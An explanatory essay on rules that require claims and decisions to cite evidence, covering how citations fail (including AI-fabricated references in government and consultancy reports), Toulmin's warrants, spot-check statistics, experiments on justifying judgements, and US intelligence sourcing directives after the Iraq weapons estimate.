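# Requiring decisions and claims to cite their evidence: how it works, what it costs and whether it helps

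## What an evidence link is and what requiring one is meant to achieve

Many organisations require report writers to show the evidence for each important statement. Intelligence agencies ask analysts to describe their sources. Aircraft operators compile evidence that an aircraft is safe to fly, medical journals expect references, and some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) publish documents that use test results to argue that a new model is safe enough to release. All of these practices depend on evidence links. An evidence link is an explicit pointer from a claim or decision to the source, test or argument that its author offers in support. Footnotes, hyperlinks and test record numbers can all serve as evidence links. The links that lead from a decision back through its claims to the original evidence form an evidence trail.

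Hardly anyone objects to requiring evidence links, but checking a link takes much more work than adding one. A page full of footnotes looks much the same whether or not anyone has opened the sources.

Suppose a manager writes a memo recommending that a company launch an AI system. The memo includes the sentence "Tests show the system cannot do X", where X is something dangerous, with a footnote citing a test report.

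### Four ways the link can fail

The test report may not exist. A link to a non-existent source is a fabricated citation, and these have become fairly common in official documents now that people draft with language models. In April 2026 South Africa withdrew its first draft national AI policy because the reference list contained fictitious sources, apparently produced by an AI system (Peyton, 2026, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*). At least six of the 67 sources were invented, according to a civil rights group's letter cited in iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*.

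A reader who finds a dead link in a footnote cannot always tell whether the source was invented or the page has moved. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule in Germany faced this problem with two 2025 reports from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. One dead link supposedly led to a Microsoft page, but its address contained the name APT29, a Russian hacking group that Microsoft itself calls Midnight Blizzard. This mismatch showed that the link was invented, as heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports* explains.

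If the report exists but never states that the system cannot do X, that is a citation error. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes software built to check citations in scholarly papers, sorts these errors by seriousness. In the more serious ones, the source is about another topic, covers the topic without containing the claim, gives different figures from those the writer reports, or contradicts the claim. A milder error is overreach, where the source supports part of the claim and the writer has stretched it. Telling these errors apart takes judgement. After several rounds of practice, three people with backgrounds in information science labelled 1,444 citations, and their agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give.

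A third failure is harder to see, because the report does contain the sentence, but the testing behind it was too weak or measured something else. The grades that He and colleagues use would miss this because they compare one text with another. A memo that accurately repeats a bad conclusion gets the top grade.

A citation is especially likely to mislead when it supports a claim that a system cannot do something, because a failed test may reflect the tester's methods rather than the system's limits. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, used a published benchmark of language models' ability to find software flaws. They raised the top score on one group of tests from 0.05 to 1.00 by designing better tools and procedures around the model. A manager who had cited the earlier score as evidence that models cannot find such flaws would have cited a real document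 correctly but drawn a false conclusion from it. The perfect score also needed careful interpretation, since Glazunov and Brand thought such systems still had a long way to go before they would matter much in practice.

A test that isn't sensitive enough can also hide a difference between two systems. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, the same as its predecessor, o1. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single right answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models on the harder version it recommends, in which the model must pick out every right answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

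Finally, the link may be stale, meaning that it was sound when the manager made it but no longer is, because the system, the claim or the evidence has changed. If engineers tested the system in March and kept improving it until June, the March report doesn't describe the June system. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to specify which version they tested and whether it was the one they released, since earlier snapshots are often less capable.

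Tests can become outdated, as systems can. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives an example from Anthropic. In reporting on one model, the company wrote that it no longer considered a biology test valid for ruling out dangerous ability, because models were scoring too well on it. For the next generation, it cited the test again and noted that the scores fell below its threshold, but did not mention its earlier judgment.

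### Why a pointer is not yet an argument

Stephen Toulmin supplied the most useful vocabulary for what is missing in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) explains it with Toulmin's own example. Someone claims that Harry is a British subject and, when asked for evidence, answers that Harry was born in Bermuda. This fact is the datum. A sceptic can accept the datum and still ask how it supports the claim. The answer is the warrant, a rule that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject.

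A warrant, then, is the reason why a piece of evidence supports a claim. Toulmin insisted that it is not one more item of information. It works as a licence to move from one statement to another, and it can be wrong when every fact is right. He added three further elements:

- The backing is what justifies the warrant, in Harry's case the nationality laws.
- The rebuttal covers the exceptions: Harry's parents may have been aliens, or Harry may since have become an American.
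- The qualifier records how strong the step is, which is why the claim should read "presumably".

In the memo, the datum in the footnote is that the system scored 40% on a test, and the claim in the sentence is that it cannot do X. The memo gives no warrant connecting the two. A warrant might be "a system able to do X would score at least 60% on this test". Its backing would be the scores of people who can do X, and its rebuttal would cover cases where the testers allowed only one attempt or withheld a tool that a real user would have. When evidence looks weak, the problem is often a warrant that does not hold, and writing the warrant down lets critics challenge it directly.

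McCaslin and colleagues give an example of the text they want, in which an imaginary developer sets out how it will interpret a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting before running it. A score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level ability, because science undergraduates reach 60% and the test is easier than real laboratory work. A score above 60% would count only slightly in favour of the ability and would call for more testing. The test can therefore provide stronger evidence against the ability than for it, and readers could not learn this from a link to the score alone.

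Published practice in 2025 fell well short of this. Reed and colleagues compared three reports from that spring, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the STREAM criteria. Although they had picked these reports partly for their detail, no developer stated concretely what result would have overturned its conclusions about the model's abilities. AI Lab Watch made the same complaint more sharply. On most of the biology tests that OpenAI reported for o3, the model matched or beat human experts, and OpenAI did not explain why it still judged that o3 fell short of the dangerous level. The company may have had good reasons, but readers could not tell how it got from the data to its conclusion.

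A warrant needs backing, and someone can always question the backing too, so an organisation can't practically demand the whole chain for every sentence. *Toulmin's Warrants (2002)* presents Toulmin's account as a practical exchange in which each element answers a challenge, so a writer has to justify a warrant only when somebody asks.

### What a link is for

The first purpose is to make writers check their own evidence. A manager who has to attach a test report must find one and read it, and may learn from it that the testers were less sure than colleagues had suggested. On this view, most of the benefit comes before anyone else sees the memo, so a rule could be worth having even if no reader ever followed a link.

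Requiring an evidence link only works if the writer looks at the evidence before making the claim. Two reports from the agency ENISA show how easily that order reverses. One of them, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), told readers that it cited primary sources in footnotes, as far as possible, to substantiate its assessments. Yet 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of the two reports were wrong, according to heise, which drew on the magazine *Der Spiegel*. ENISA blamed human error and said it had let an AI make "minor editorial revisions". Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers who found the faults, said, "All it would have taken was one click." When a footnote took some effort to produce, its presence was modest evidence that somebody had handled the source, but readers can no longer infer this now that software can write footnotes.

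The second purpose is to let a reader check the claim. This depends on the claim as much as on the link, because a vague claim can't be tested. In *I consider “pretending to have sources and reasons” a worse sin*, a writer who checks non-fiction books describes struggling at length to check the claim that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate "more favorable" to entrepreneurs than continental Europe had. The book's author had not explained what "more favorable" meant or how anyone had established it. The same checker gave some credit to another book whose claims turned out to lack support, because they were at least concrete enough to check. "Cannot do X" is also too vague to check unless the memo defines X.

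The readers best placed to check a claim sometimes don't need a link. The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations* reports that the consultancy KPMG withdrew a 2025 report on AI agents after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and other organisations named in it said its statements about their use of AI were untrue or misleading.

The third purpose is to support later investigations. If the system does X two years after launch, an investigator will want to know what the manager had read, which version the testers had examined, and whether anyone had mentioned a later test. An evidence trail with dates and versions can settle these questions when people's memories can't. The trail needs every link to be sound. If it has four links and each independently has a 90% chance of being sound, the whole trail has only about a 66% chance.

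Correcting a report's references gives current readers better footnotes but may frustrate an investigator who needs to know what was first published. ENISA corrected its threat report, and the change log at the back now has two entries, for December 2025 and January 2026, each consisting only of the words "References edited". Someone trying to reconstruct the original version would need the old file.

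Scholars usually give slightly different reasons for citing sources. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review (2026)*, a study of 100 fabricated citations at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, lists supporting claims with evidence, tracing findings to their origin, and crediting earlier authors. Credit matters a great deal in science but hardly at all in a launch memo, where nobody is competing for recognition, though somebody may have to answer for the decision.

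### How much a rule can demand

The weakest rule requires only that the writer cite something. This makes a claim with no citation easy to spot, but the reader still has to judge whether the evidence cited for a claim supports it.

A more demanding rule also requires the writer to describe the source's quality. The manager would have to add that an in-house team ran the test over two days and gave the system one attempt at each task. United States intelligence agencies adopted such a rule after their mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons.

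An even stricter rule requires the warrant, so the writer must argue why the evidence supports the claim. The main example is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers can produce a safety case that has the required form but whose evidence does not support it, as they did for Britain's Nimrod aircraft.

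The strongest rules add external review, in which people outside the organisation assess whether the evidence supports the claims. How much this adds depends on what the reviewers check. In 2026, two large AI research conferences rejected papers over bad references. The programme chairs of ICLR (2026) checked every flagged reference by hand, had at least three people review each paper concerned, and rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication, subject to appeal. ACL, a conference on computational linguistics, went further and rejected over 100 papers that it had already accepted. Both conferences were checking only whether the cited work existed, so a paper whose references were real but did not support its claims would have passed.

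Reviewers' own claims need evidence links too. *Audit Cards (2025)*, an analysis of published evaluations of AI systems, found that most omitted the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. Without that information, readers can't properly assess a claim that "independent experts agree", even if it has a citation.

### What a spot check can and cannot tell

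Few organisations have the resources to follow every evidence link, so checkers usually do a spot check, in which they follow some of the links and draw conclusions about the rest.

Say the memo has grown into a report with 200 links, of which 10% are bad. A checker draws 20 at random. Each has a 90% chance of being sound, so the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12%. The checker therefore finds at least one bad link with a probability of about 88%. (Strictly it is 89%, because nobody draws the same link twice.) The same formula gives the chance of catching at least one bad link in other cases:

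| Share of links that are bad | 10 checked | 20 checked | 50 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | over 99% |

Real documents fall across this whole range. About 5% of ENISA's footnotes were wrong (26 of 492), so a colleague who checked 20 before publication would have had about a two-in-three chance of finding a wrong one. Six of South Africa's 67 sources, or 9%, are known to be invented. The research firm GPTZero found that only five of the 45 citations in KPMG's report pointed correctly to their source, according to The Indian Express. At that rate, even a check of two citations would have found a fault 99 times in 100.

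A sample of 20 links gives only a rough estimate of a report's error rate. If the checker finds two bad links, the estimate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. In a report with 200 links, that could mean anywhere from two or three bad links to more than 60. Even a sample with no bad links is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 14%.

All this assumes a random sample, but people naturally choose what is easy to check. Aceso Under Glass' *what comes after epistemic spot checks* (2019) describes the method as sampling a book's claims on the assumption that the sample represents the whole, but notes that the claims differ greatly. One search confirms that the emperor Valerian ended his life as a Persian prisoner. The claim that nobody built ships larger than Roman ones until the 15th century looks just as simple, but a quick search misleadingly appears to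 confirm it. Even a random sample of links cannot reveal evidence that was left out, so a writer who cites only the favourable tests may have 200 sound links and a false conclusion.

The larger problem is that some links matter more than others. A claim is load-bearing if its failure would change the conclusion or the decision, as "the system cannot do X" surely would in a launch memo. A checker who draws 20 of 200 links at random has only a 10% chance of checking that claim's link. If the decision rests on five such links, the checker will miss all five 59% of the time.

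The writer can fix this with almost no extra work by marking the links the decision depends on. The checker then follows all five and uses the remaining 15 checks on a random sample of the others. The chance of detecting a general error rate of 10% drops from 88% to about 79%, but every link that could overturn the decision is checked. McCaslin and colleagues ask for something similar when they require developers to state explicitly if a test is not central to the safety assessment, so that outsiders can concentrate on the tests that are. AI Lab Watch found that Anthropic's 2025 report mostly left out which tests its conclusions depended on. A writer may prefer to leave the weakest link unmarked, so the checker should also pick a few unmarked claims and ask whether the decision would still hold if they were false.

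### Questions to ask of any such rule

Rules that require evidence links differ in what must be linked and who checks the links. South Africa's draft had a reference list, which was enough to meet the weakest rule. Nobody verified the entries before the government published them, and outsiders checked them afterwards.

Responses to a failed link vary widely. South Africa's minister withdrew the policy and promised consequences for those responsible. Deloitte, as iAfrica reports, refunded part of its fee for an Australian government study with faulty references. When journalists found non-existent studies in a 2025 American government report on children's health, the White House press secretary called them "formatting issues" and officials posted a revised version within hours. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* includes a reply to this defence, which is that a reader can still find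 the source when a writer has typed "Smtih" for "Smith", but not when the paper was invented. That seems right, though the damage to the conclusion still depends on whether it relied on the claim being cited.

Then there is the cost, in the hours of writers and checkers and in whatever else they might have done with them.

The hardest question is whether requiring evidence changes decisions, since it can improve an organisation's documents without affecting its choices. A failed link stopped South Africa's draft policy, at least for a time. But the draft proposed a National AI Commission, an ethics board and a regulatory authority, and its writers would quite possibly have proposed all three even if the bibliography had been flawless.

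## Experiments in which people had to justify their judgements

Organisations usually apply a rule requiring evidence to everyone at once, so it is hard to tell whether the rule changes decisions. Psychologists have tested a related requirement more cleanly, by telling only some participants that they will have to justify their judgements and comparing what the two groups decide.

Researchers use "accountability" to mean the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. The effect depends largely on the audience and the timing. People think more self-critically if they learn, before making up their minds, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know, because they have to prepare for objections from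 several sides. People who know what the audience thinks tend to agree with it, and people who have already committed themselves to a judgement tend to look for arguments to defend it.

Both of the unhelpful conditions are common at work. The manager writing the launch memo probably knows what the chief executive hopes to read, and may have promised a launch date before opening the test report. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with staff from several advertising agencies, simulated a meeting about advertising copy. It found that accountable managers sometimes emphasised information that was acceptable to the group they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

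### Reasons before the verdict or after it

In one experiment in the doctoral dissertation *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016), Zhuang Liu tested whether it mattered when serving Chinese judges wrote the reasons for their verdicts. The judges considered a case in which a poor motorcyclist, rushing his pregnant wife to hospital, hit a man who then needed 56 days of hospital treatment. The law required full compensation, which was more than the motorcyclist could easily afford. Some judges wrote their reasons before giving a verdict, and the others wrote them afterwards.

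Of the 37 judges who wrote their reasons first, 24 (65%) ordered full compensation, compared with 14 of the 44 (32%) who gave their verdict first. A difference this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. The judges who wrote their reasons first also reported less confidence in their decisions (56% against 69%).

Liu measured whether judges followed the law, not whether their verdicts were right, so someone who thinks courts should show mercy might prefer the second group's verdicts. The result still matters for any rule about attaching reasons or evidence, because both groups gave reasons with their verdicts and would have complied equally with a rule that applied only to the finished document.

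In another experiment, Liu told some judges that outsiders would see and discuss their decisions. This publicity had no detectable effect, but the experiment included only about 50 judges, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Answering for the method or for the result

An organisation can judge people on how they reached a decision (process accountability) or on how it turned out (outcome accountability). A rule requiring evidence links is a form of process accountability, which most researchers long thought was the better kind. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), who had people judge other people's attitudes, compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, because it adds pressure without telling anyone how to do better.

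Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, pointed out that nearly all the earlier experiments lasted a single session and used stable tasks, in which good methods fairly reliably produce good answers. They ran a ten-month test in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 1,850 volunteers, most of them American and highly educated, could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They gave probabilities and written justifications, and could update both.

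The researchers randomly assigned these volunteers to answer for their process, their accuracy or an equal mixture of the two. Everyone in the comparison received the same training in forecasting methods. Those answering for process got a monthly score. Half of it came from other forecasters, who rated how useful the justifications were and how well they applied the training. The other half depended on how often people updated their forecasts, how many hyperlinks they put in their justifications, how many news links they clicked and how many longer comments they wrote.

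Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, and someone who always says "50%" on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The last column below shows the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the right answer on every yes-or-no question to get each score.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Equivalent probability on the right answer |
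|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |
| Nothing | 0.411 | 55% |

The gap between accuracy and process was small, at 0.23 standard deviations, but it grew over the season. It was clearer in group averages than among individuals, where it was barely significant on the Brier score and disappeared on another measure.

The gap is larger, at 0.49 standard deviations, in the comparison with forecasters who were not held accountable for anything, but this comparison is less trustworthy. Those forecasters were recruited separately and received neither training nor feedback. The lack of training probably mattered little, since an untrained group held accountable for accuracy did as well as the trained one, but the lack of feedback may have mattered more. Feedback also differed within the main experiment. People held accountable for accuracy saw their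 accuracy scores whenever a question closed, while those held accountable for process learned the outcome but did not get their full scores until the season ended. Some of the advantage may therefore come from seeing one's errors rather than from being held accountable for them.

Process accountability produced more persuasive justifications. Readers changed their forecasts after 10.6% of the justifications they saw from the process group, compared with 8.2% from the accuracy group. Across all groups, 85% of these changes were improvements, so a team would benefit from more of them. But each change improved accuracy by about the same amount whichever group had written the justification, so readers had little reason to think a more convincing justification would help them more.

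The nature of the task seems to explain part of the disagreement with earlier research. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which people made judgements from several clues at once. Process accountability consistently helped when the task was simple and people could weigh each clue separately, but it gave no such advantage when they had to read the clues in combination. Another experiment found that having to justify the judgement process had no effect on accuracy or strategy use (*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*).

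### Judges and an unsympathetic defendant

*Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) reports Liu's best-known experiment, which tested whether writing reasons keeps judges from being biased by dislike of the defendant. His dissertation gives the figures from an earlier version.

Liu gave 145 serving judges attending training classes in Zhejiang province a case about a woman whom three men had robbed. She chased their motorcycle in her car and hit it, and one of the robbers died. The judges had to decide whether this was lawful self-defence or manslaughter, and to set a sentence. Liu also told about half of them that the woman was a government official and that the stolen money was a bribe, which another court would deal with. The bribe had no legal bearing on self-defence, so any effect it had on the sentence was bias.

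Some judges decided straight away, some had to write their reasons first, and some had to wait one minute before entering a decision. Their average sentences, in years, were as follows.

| Procedure | Bribe mentioned | Bribe not mentioned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide straight away | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Wait one minute first | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

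Writing reasons cut the gap by about three-quarters, but each cell had only about 25 judges, and the direct test of whether the gap had shrunk reached only the 10% significance level. The effect on verdicts is even less clear. The bribe raised the conviction rate by 15 percentage points among judges who decided straight away and by 14 points among those who waited, but made almost no difference among those who wrote first. None of these differences was statistically significant.

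Liu also tested whether writing reasons simply makes judges choose sentences closer to the middle. He gave the same judges a theft case and told some of them that the thief had a recent conviction, which is grounds for a longer sentence under Chinese law. They added roughly a year for the conviction under all three procedures. Writing reasons seems to have weakened the influence of the irrelevant fact but not of the relevant one.

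On sentences, the one-minute wait did just as well as writing a justification, which suggests that the benefit comes from stopping to think rather than from the writing itself. If so, a written justification is a fairly laborious way to make people pause, although it leaves a record that others can read.

The published article adds a study in which judges delegated the writing of reasons, much as some judges do with law clerks, and this reinforced the bias. A manager who decides and then asks an assistant or a language model to find supporting references is in a similar position.

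Attempts to find the same benefit elsewhere have run into the problem that there may be little bias to remove. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, asked 239 professional and 372 lay judges in Sweden how far an eyewitness's earlier conviction affected his credibility, and tested the effect of having them give reasons on both sides. On average, both groups showed little bias. The technique had worked better in a study, cited by Liu, of car experts estimating prices. An irrelevant starting figure influenced the experts less when the researchers had them discuss reasons against it.

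### The reasons people write down

Even when writing reasons improves a decision, the written reasons may not be the ones that produced it. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave judges an appeal to decide and varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. It had no detectable effect, while the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45% between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

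The same researchers later found nearly the reverse in China, where judges may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment and most say that precedent plays little or no role. In an experiment by Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021), precedent appeared to significantly influence Chinese judges. The judges usually read the earlier cases before the statutes and spent longer on the cases, but rarely mentioned them.

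In the first experiment, judges cited a source that had not influenced their decisions, and in the second they left out one that had. Both groups were following local conventions about what a judgment should contain. An investigator who used the citations to reconstruct how the judges had reached their decisions would have been misled both times, even though nobody had invented or misquoted a source. This seriously limits the value of evidence trails as a record of why people decided as they did, though they may still be a good record of whether a decision has support.

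Some of this is probably deliberate. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that Chinese judges influenced by irrelevant facts could use a range of legal techniques to justify the result. According to China Justice Observer's *Chinese Judges Learning How to Write Reasons for Judgment*, many Chinese judges write as little as possible because longer reasons make their mistakes easier to find.

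### When giving reasons makes judgement worse

The best-known evidence that analysing one's reasons can worsen judgement comes from *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991). In one study, 49 college students rated several brands of strawberry jam. Those who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with experts' ratings than those who simply gave their preferences. In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses, and those who analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion.

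Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) offered an explanation. People often form satisfactory preferences without analysing them. When asked for reasons, they report whatever comes to mind, which may not be what shaped their preference, and may then change their preference to fit those reasons. A student who likes a jam for a flavour that is hard to describe might talk about its texture instead and end up preferring a different jam.

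Liu argues that this is not a problem for judges, because legal decisions call for analysis while jam is a matter of taste, and cites other research in which deliberation hurt performance on an aesthetic task. This distinction seems fair, and most of the claims that a safety document's conclusions depend on are more like legal decisions than matters of taste. But some expert judgement depends on recognising a pattern that the expert cannot fully put into words. An engineer may have good grounds for unease about a test result but no document to cite, and a strict citation rule could lead the engineer to leave the worry out.

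More recent work suggests that giving reasons often has no effect in either direction. *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?* (Blumenau, 2025) surveyed more than 4,000 people in Britain about issues such as the minimum wage and the top rate of income tax. Half had to write down the reasons for their view before giving it. They took the task seriously, spending a median of 69 seconds on each issue before answering, compared with 6 seconds for the others.

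Giving reasons made almost no difference. People who gave reasons disagreed with one another as much as those who didn't, and were no more likely to give the same answer a few months later. The correlation between answers in the two waves rose by 0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.039 to 0.049). Their views on different issues were slightly more consistent with one another in the first sample, but not in the second. Blumenau thinks the results fit the theory that people form political attitudes by instinct and find reasons afterwards.

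Unlike the jam study, this experiment could not compare people's answers with those of experts, since there are no experts to say what the right tax rate is. Respondents had to give reasons for their answers, but with no prospect of being questioned about them. The experiment does show that a minute of writing is not enough by itself to change opinions that people already hold.

### Officials who could avoid the paperwork

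Edward Stiglitz, a law professor, studied American procurement officials, who had more at stake. Until March 2011, they could award contracts without competition or explanation to small businesses owned by disadvantaged people. The government then began to require a public justification for any of these contracts above $20 million awarded without competition. Smaller contracts stayed exempt, so Stiglitz could compare them with the larger ones.

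The working paper *Empty Reasons?* (Stiglitz, 2021) estimated that the requirement reduced the share of large contracts awarded without competition by 35 to 50 percentage points. The higher estimates came from comparing contracts just above and just below the $20 million threshold. The published version (Stiglitz, 2025) reports that sophisticated parties had sorted themselves around the threshold, which makes that comparison unreliable. Its main analysis instead compares how large and small contracts changed after the reform, and still shows a substantial rise in competition.

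These were real decisions, and the requirement clearly changed them, but it is less clear that officials reasoned better. They had to write a justification only if they skipped the competition, so many may have held one because it was less trouble. Congress wanted more competition, so the rule pushed officials in the intended direction. A similar rule could do harm if a company required evidence from staff who wanted to delay a launch but not from those who wanted to go ahead.

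The programme also had side effects. Agencies made fewer large awards. Firms near Washington became more likely to win them and firms with tribal connections less likely, perhaps because the firms near Washington had easier access to lawyers who knew how to write the justifications.

### From justifying to citing

Hardly any of these experiments required participants to link to a source. The judges in Liu's experiment could meet the requirement with an argument they had thought up on the spot. In Toulmin's terms, having to justify a judgement mostly means supplying the warrant (the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim), while having to cite means supplying the datum (the evidence itself).

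The findings therefore apply most directly to stricter rules, such as those for safety cases, and much less to a rule that a reference list can satisfy, since someone can add a reference without stopping to think. But an outsider can check a citation more easily than someone's reasoning. If writers know from the start that somebody outside their team will check some of their citations, their situation is close to the one in which Lerner and Tetlock found accountability most useful.

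An experiment on legal interpretation by Katz (2025) comes nearer to testing a duty to rely on a source. It asked 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners to decide cases in which they might sympathise with one side. Sympathy influenced their decisions less when they were told to follow the plain meaning of the legal text than when they had to consider what the legislature intended or what policy would be best. Tying the decision to a text apparently reduced the effect of sympathy, but the participants could not choose the text, whereas the writer of a memo can usually choose which reports to cite.

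The forecasting tournament is the only experiment described here that counted links supplied by the people making the judgements. Other researchers have experimented with software developers who had recorded links to follow and with readers who saw citations in AI answers, but these people used links rather than supplying them. Hyperlinks made up an eighth of the tournament's process score. Chang and colleagues included them because forecasters who added more links in earlier seasons had tended to be more accurate. The forecasters did not know that links counted, so we cannot tell from the tournament what would happen if an organisation demanded them. People who read widely probably add more links and make better forecasts, but demanding links from everyone else would not necessarily make them read more.

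## US intelligence: sourcing rules after the Iraq weapons estimate

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies told policymakers in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal joint assessment, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They had written the estimate in under three weeks. The United States invaded Iraq the following March, and its inspectors then found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme.

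The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that most of the estimate's major judgements either went further than the underlying reporting or had no support in it. A presidential commission, usually called the WMD Commission, reached similar conclusions in 2005. Its most striking example was the claim that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. Nearly all the American information about these laboratories came from an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named "Curveball", who had invented the story he told German intelligence officers.

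The Germans passed on reports of their interviews with Curveball, and the Americans had almost no direct contact with him before the war. Some CIA officers doubted his story, but policymakers did not hear about their doubts. Readers of the estimate could not have seen how much of it depended on him. It also drew on a few other informants, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator. His material appeared in the estimate anyway, five months later.

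The commission recommended that analysts show the sourcing for all their assessments and let readers see it wherever security allowed. Congress had already created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) in December 2004 to oversee the agencies, and had written four standards for analysis into law. These later grew to nine (Bishop 2024, *Benchmarking Best Practices*). In 2007, ODNI issued Directive 206, on sourcing, and Directive 203, on the quality of analysis as a whole. It revised both in 2015.

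### What an analyst has to cite

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206) requires a numbered endnote whenever an analyst names a source or relies on one for a specific part of the analysis. The rule covers judgements, the confidence levels attached to them, and alternative views. Each endnote gives the source's producer, its date, and an identifier that readers with the right clearance can use to retrieve the source.

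Analysts should cite the most original source that has the information in a usable form, which helps keep one source from being mistaken for several. Curveball's interviews produced about 100 reports. An analyst who cited ten of them, or ten later papers that drew on them, would have seemed to have ten sources instead of one.

A reader who opens the source should be able to see why it is relevant. If its relevance isn't clear, perhaps because the source only makes sense alongside another, the analyst has to explain the connection in the text. This comes close to requiring a warrant, but it applies only when the relevance is unclear, and a relevant source may still not support the claim much.

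Analysts must also describe anything about a source's quality that matters to the judgement. A source descriptor might cover how an informant got the information, whether anyone has validated it, how old it is, and whether the informant has a motive to deceive. ODNI prefers descriptors to appear in the main text, where readers will see them. For Curveball, an accurate descriptor might have been "a single defector, interviewed by a foreign service, whose account nobody has confirmed". A policymaker who read that beside a confident sentence about mobile laboratories would probably have asked questions.

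Analysts must take their descriptions of secret sources from the collectors' reports, and must flag and explain any substantial change. This stops analysts from making a weak source sound stronger, but if collectors leave out their doubts, analysts will tend to leave them out too. The CIA officers who distrusted Curveball did not write the reports that analysts read, so a description faithful to those reports might have made him sound too reliable.

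ODNI "strongly encouraged" analysts to write a source summary statement for the report as a whole. The statement covers the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence, which sources agree or conflict, and which matter most to the key judgements. A reader with time to check only a few sources could use it to find the ones behind the most important claims. It is odd that the statement is optional when the endnote format is compulsory, though ODNI says the statement matters more as a report gets more complex.

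Most academic authors would find the rules against padding source lists strict. Analysts may list background reading separately if they give a reason for each item, but not merely to show how widely they have read. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) repeats the advice against exhaustive lists, because shorter ones help other agencies decide quickly whether they can reuse a report.

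### Exceptions and deadlines

An agency can request an exemption for a whole type of report if it expects urgent operational needs to repeatedly interfere with compliance. In a crisis, it can also issue a report without full sourcing, as long as it reissues it with the sourcing within 30 days.

This seems a reasonable compromise, since a late warning may be worthless. But policymakers may decide before the endnotes arrive. Congress voted to authorise the Iraq war less than two weeks after receiving the weapons estimate. Such an estimate probably wouldn't qualify as urgent under Directive 206, but if it had, the agencies could have added the endnotes after the vote and still met the deadline.

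Agencies must keep a copy of any source that might change or disappear, such as a web page or a phone call, for at least a year. For estimates with a stated time horizon, they must keep the copy for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. Reviews sometimes start after these periods end. For example, the CIA began its review of a 2016 assessment, discussed below, in 2025.

Agencies also have to remove the sourcing from any version they release to the public. So even when outsiders can read a conclusion, they can't trace the evidence behind it and have to rely on officials to check it.

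Software inside the agencies can also read the citations. ODNI's *Source Citations*, a technical specification, gives two reasons for encoding them: collectors can see how often analysts use their material, and analysts can trace information from its collection to the judgements based on it. Such records would have been useful in May 2002, because an agency that discovers an informant was lying could use them to find every report that cited him.

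### Citing public data and AI output

Directive 206 gives analysts little guidance on citing social media posts, commercial databases or AI-written summaries. ODNI addressed this in December 2024 with a standard for public and commercial information. Federal News Network reported that it replaced a non-public 2017 version. The new standard covers both generative AI and models that classify data.

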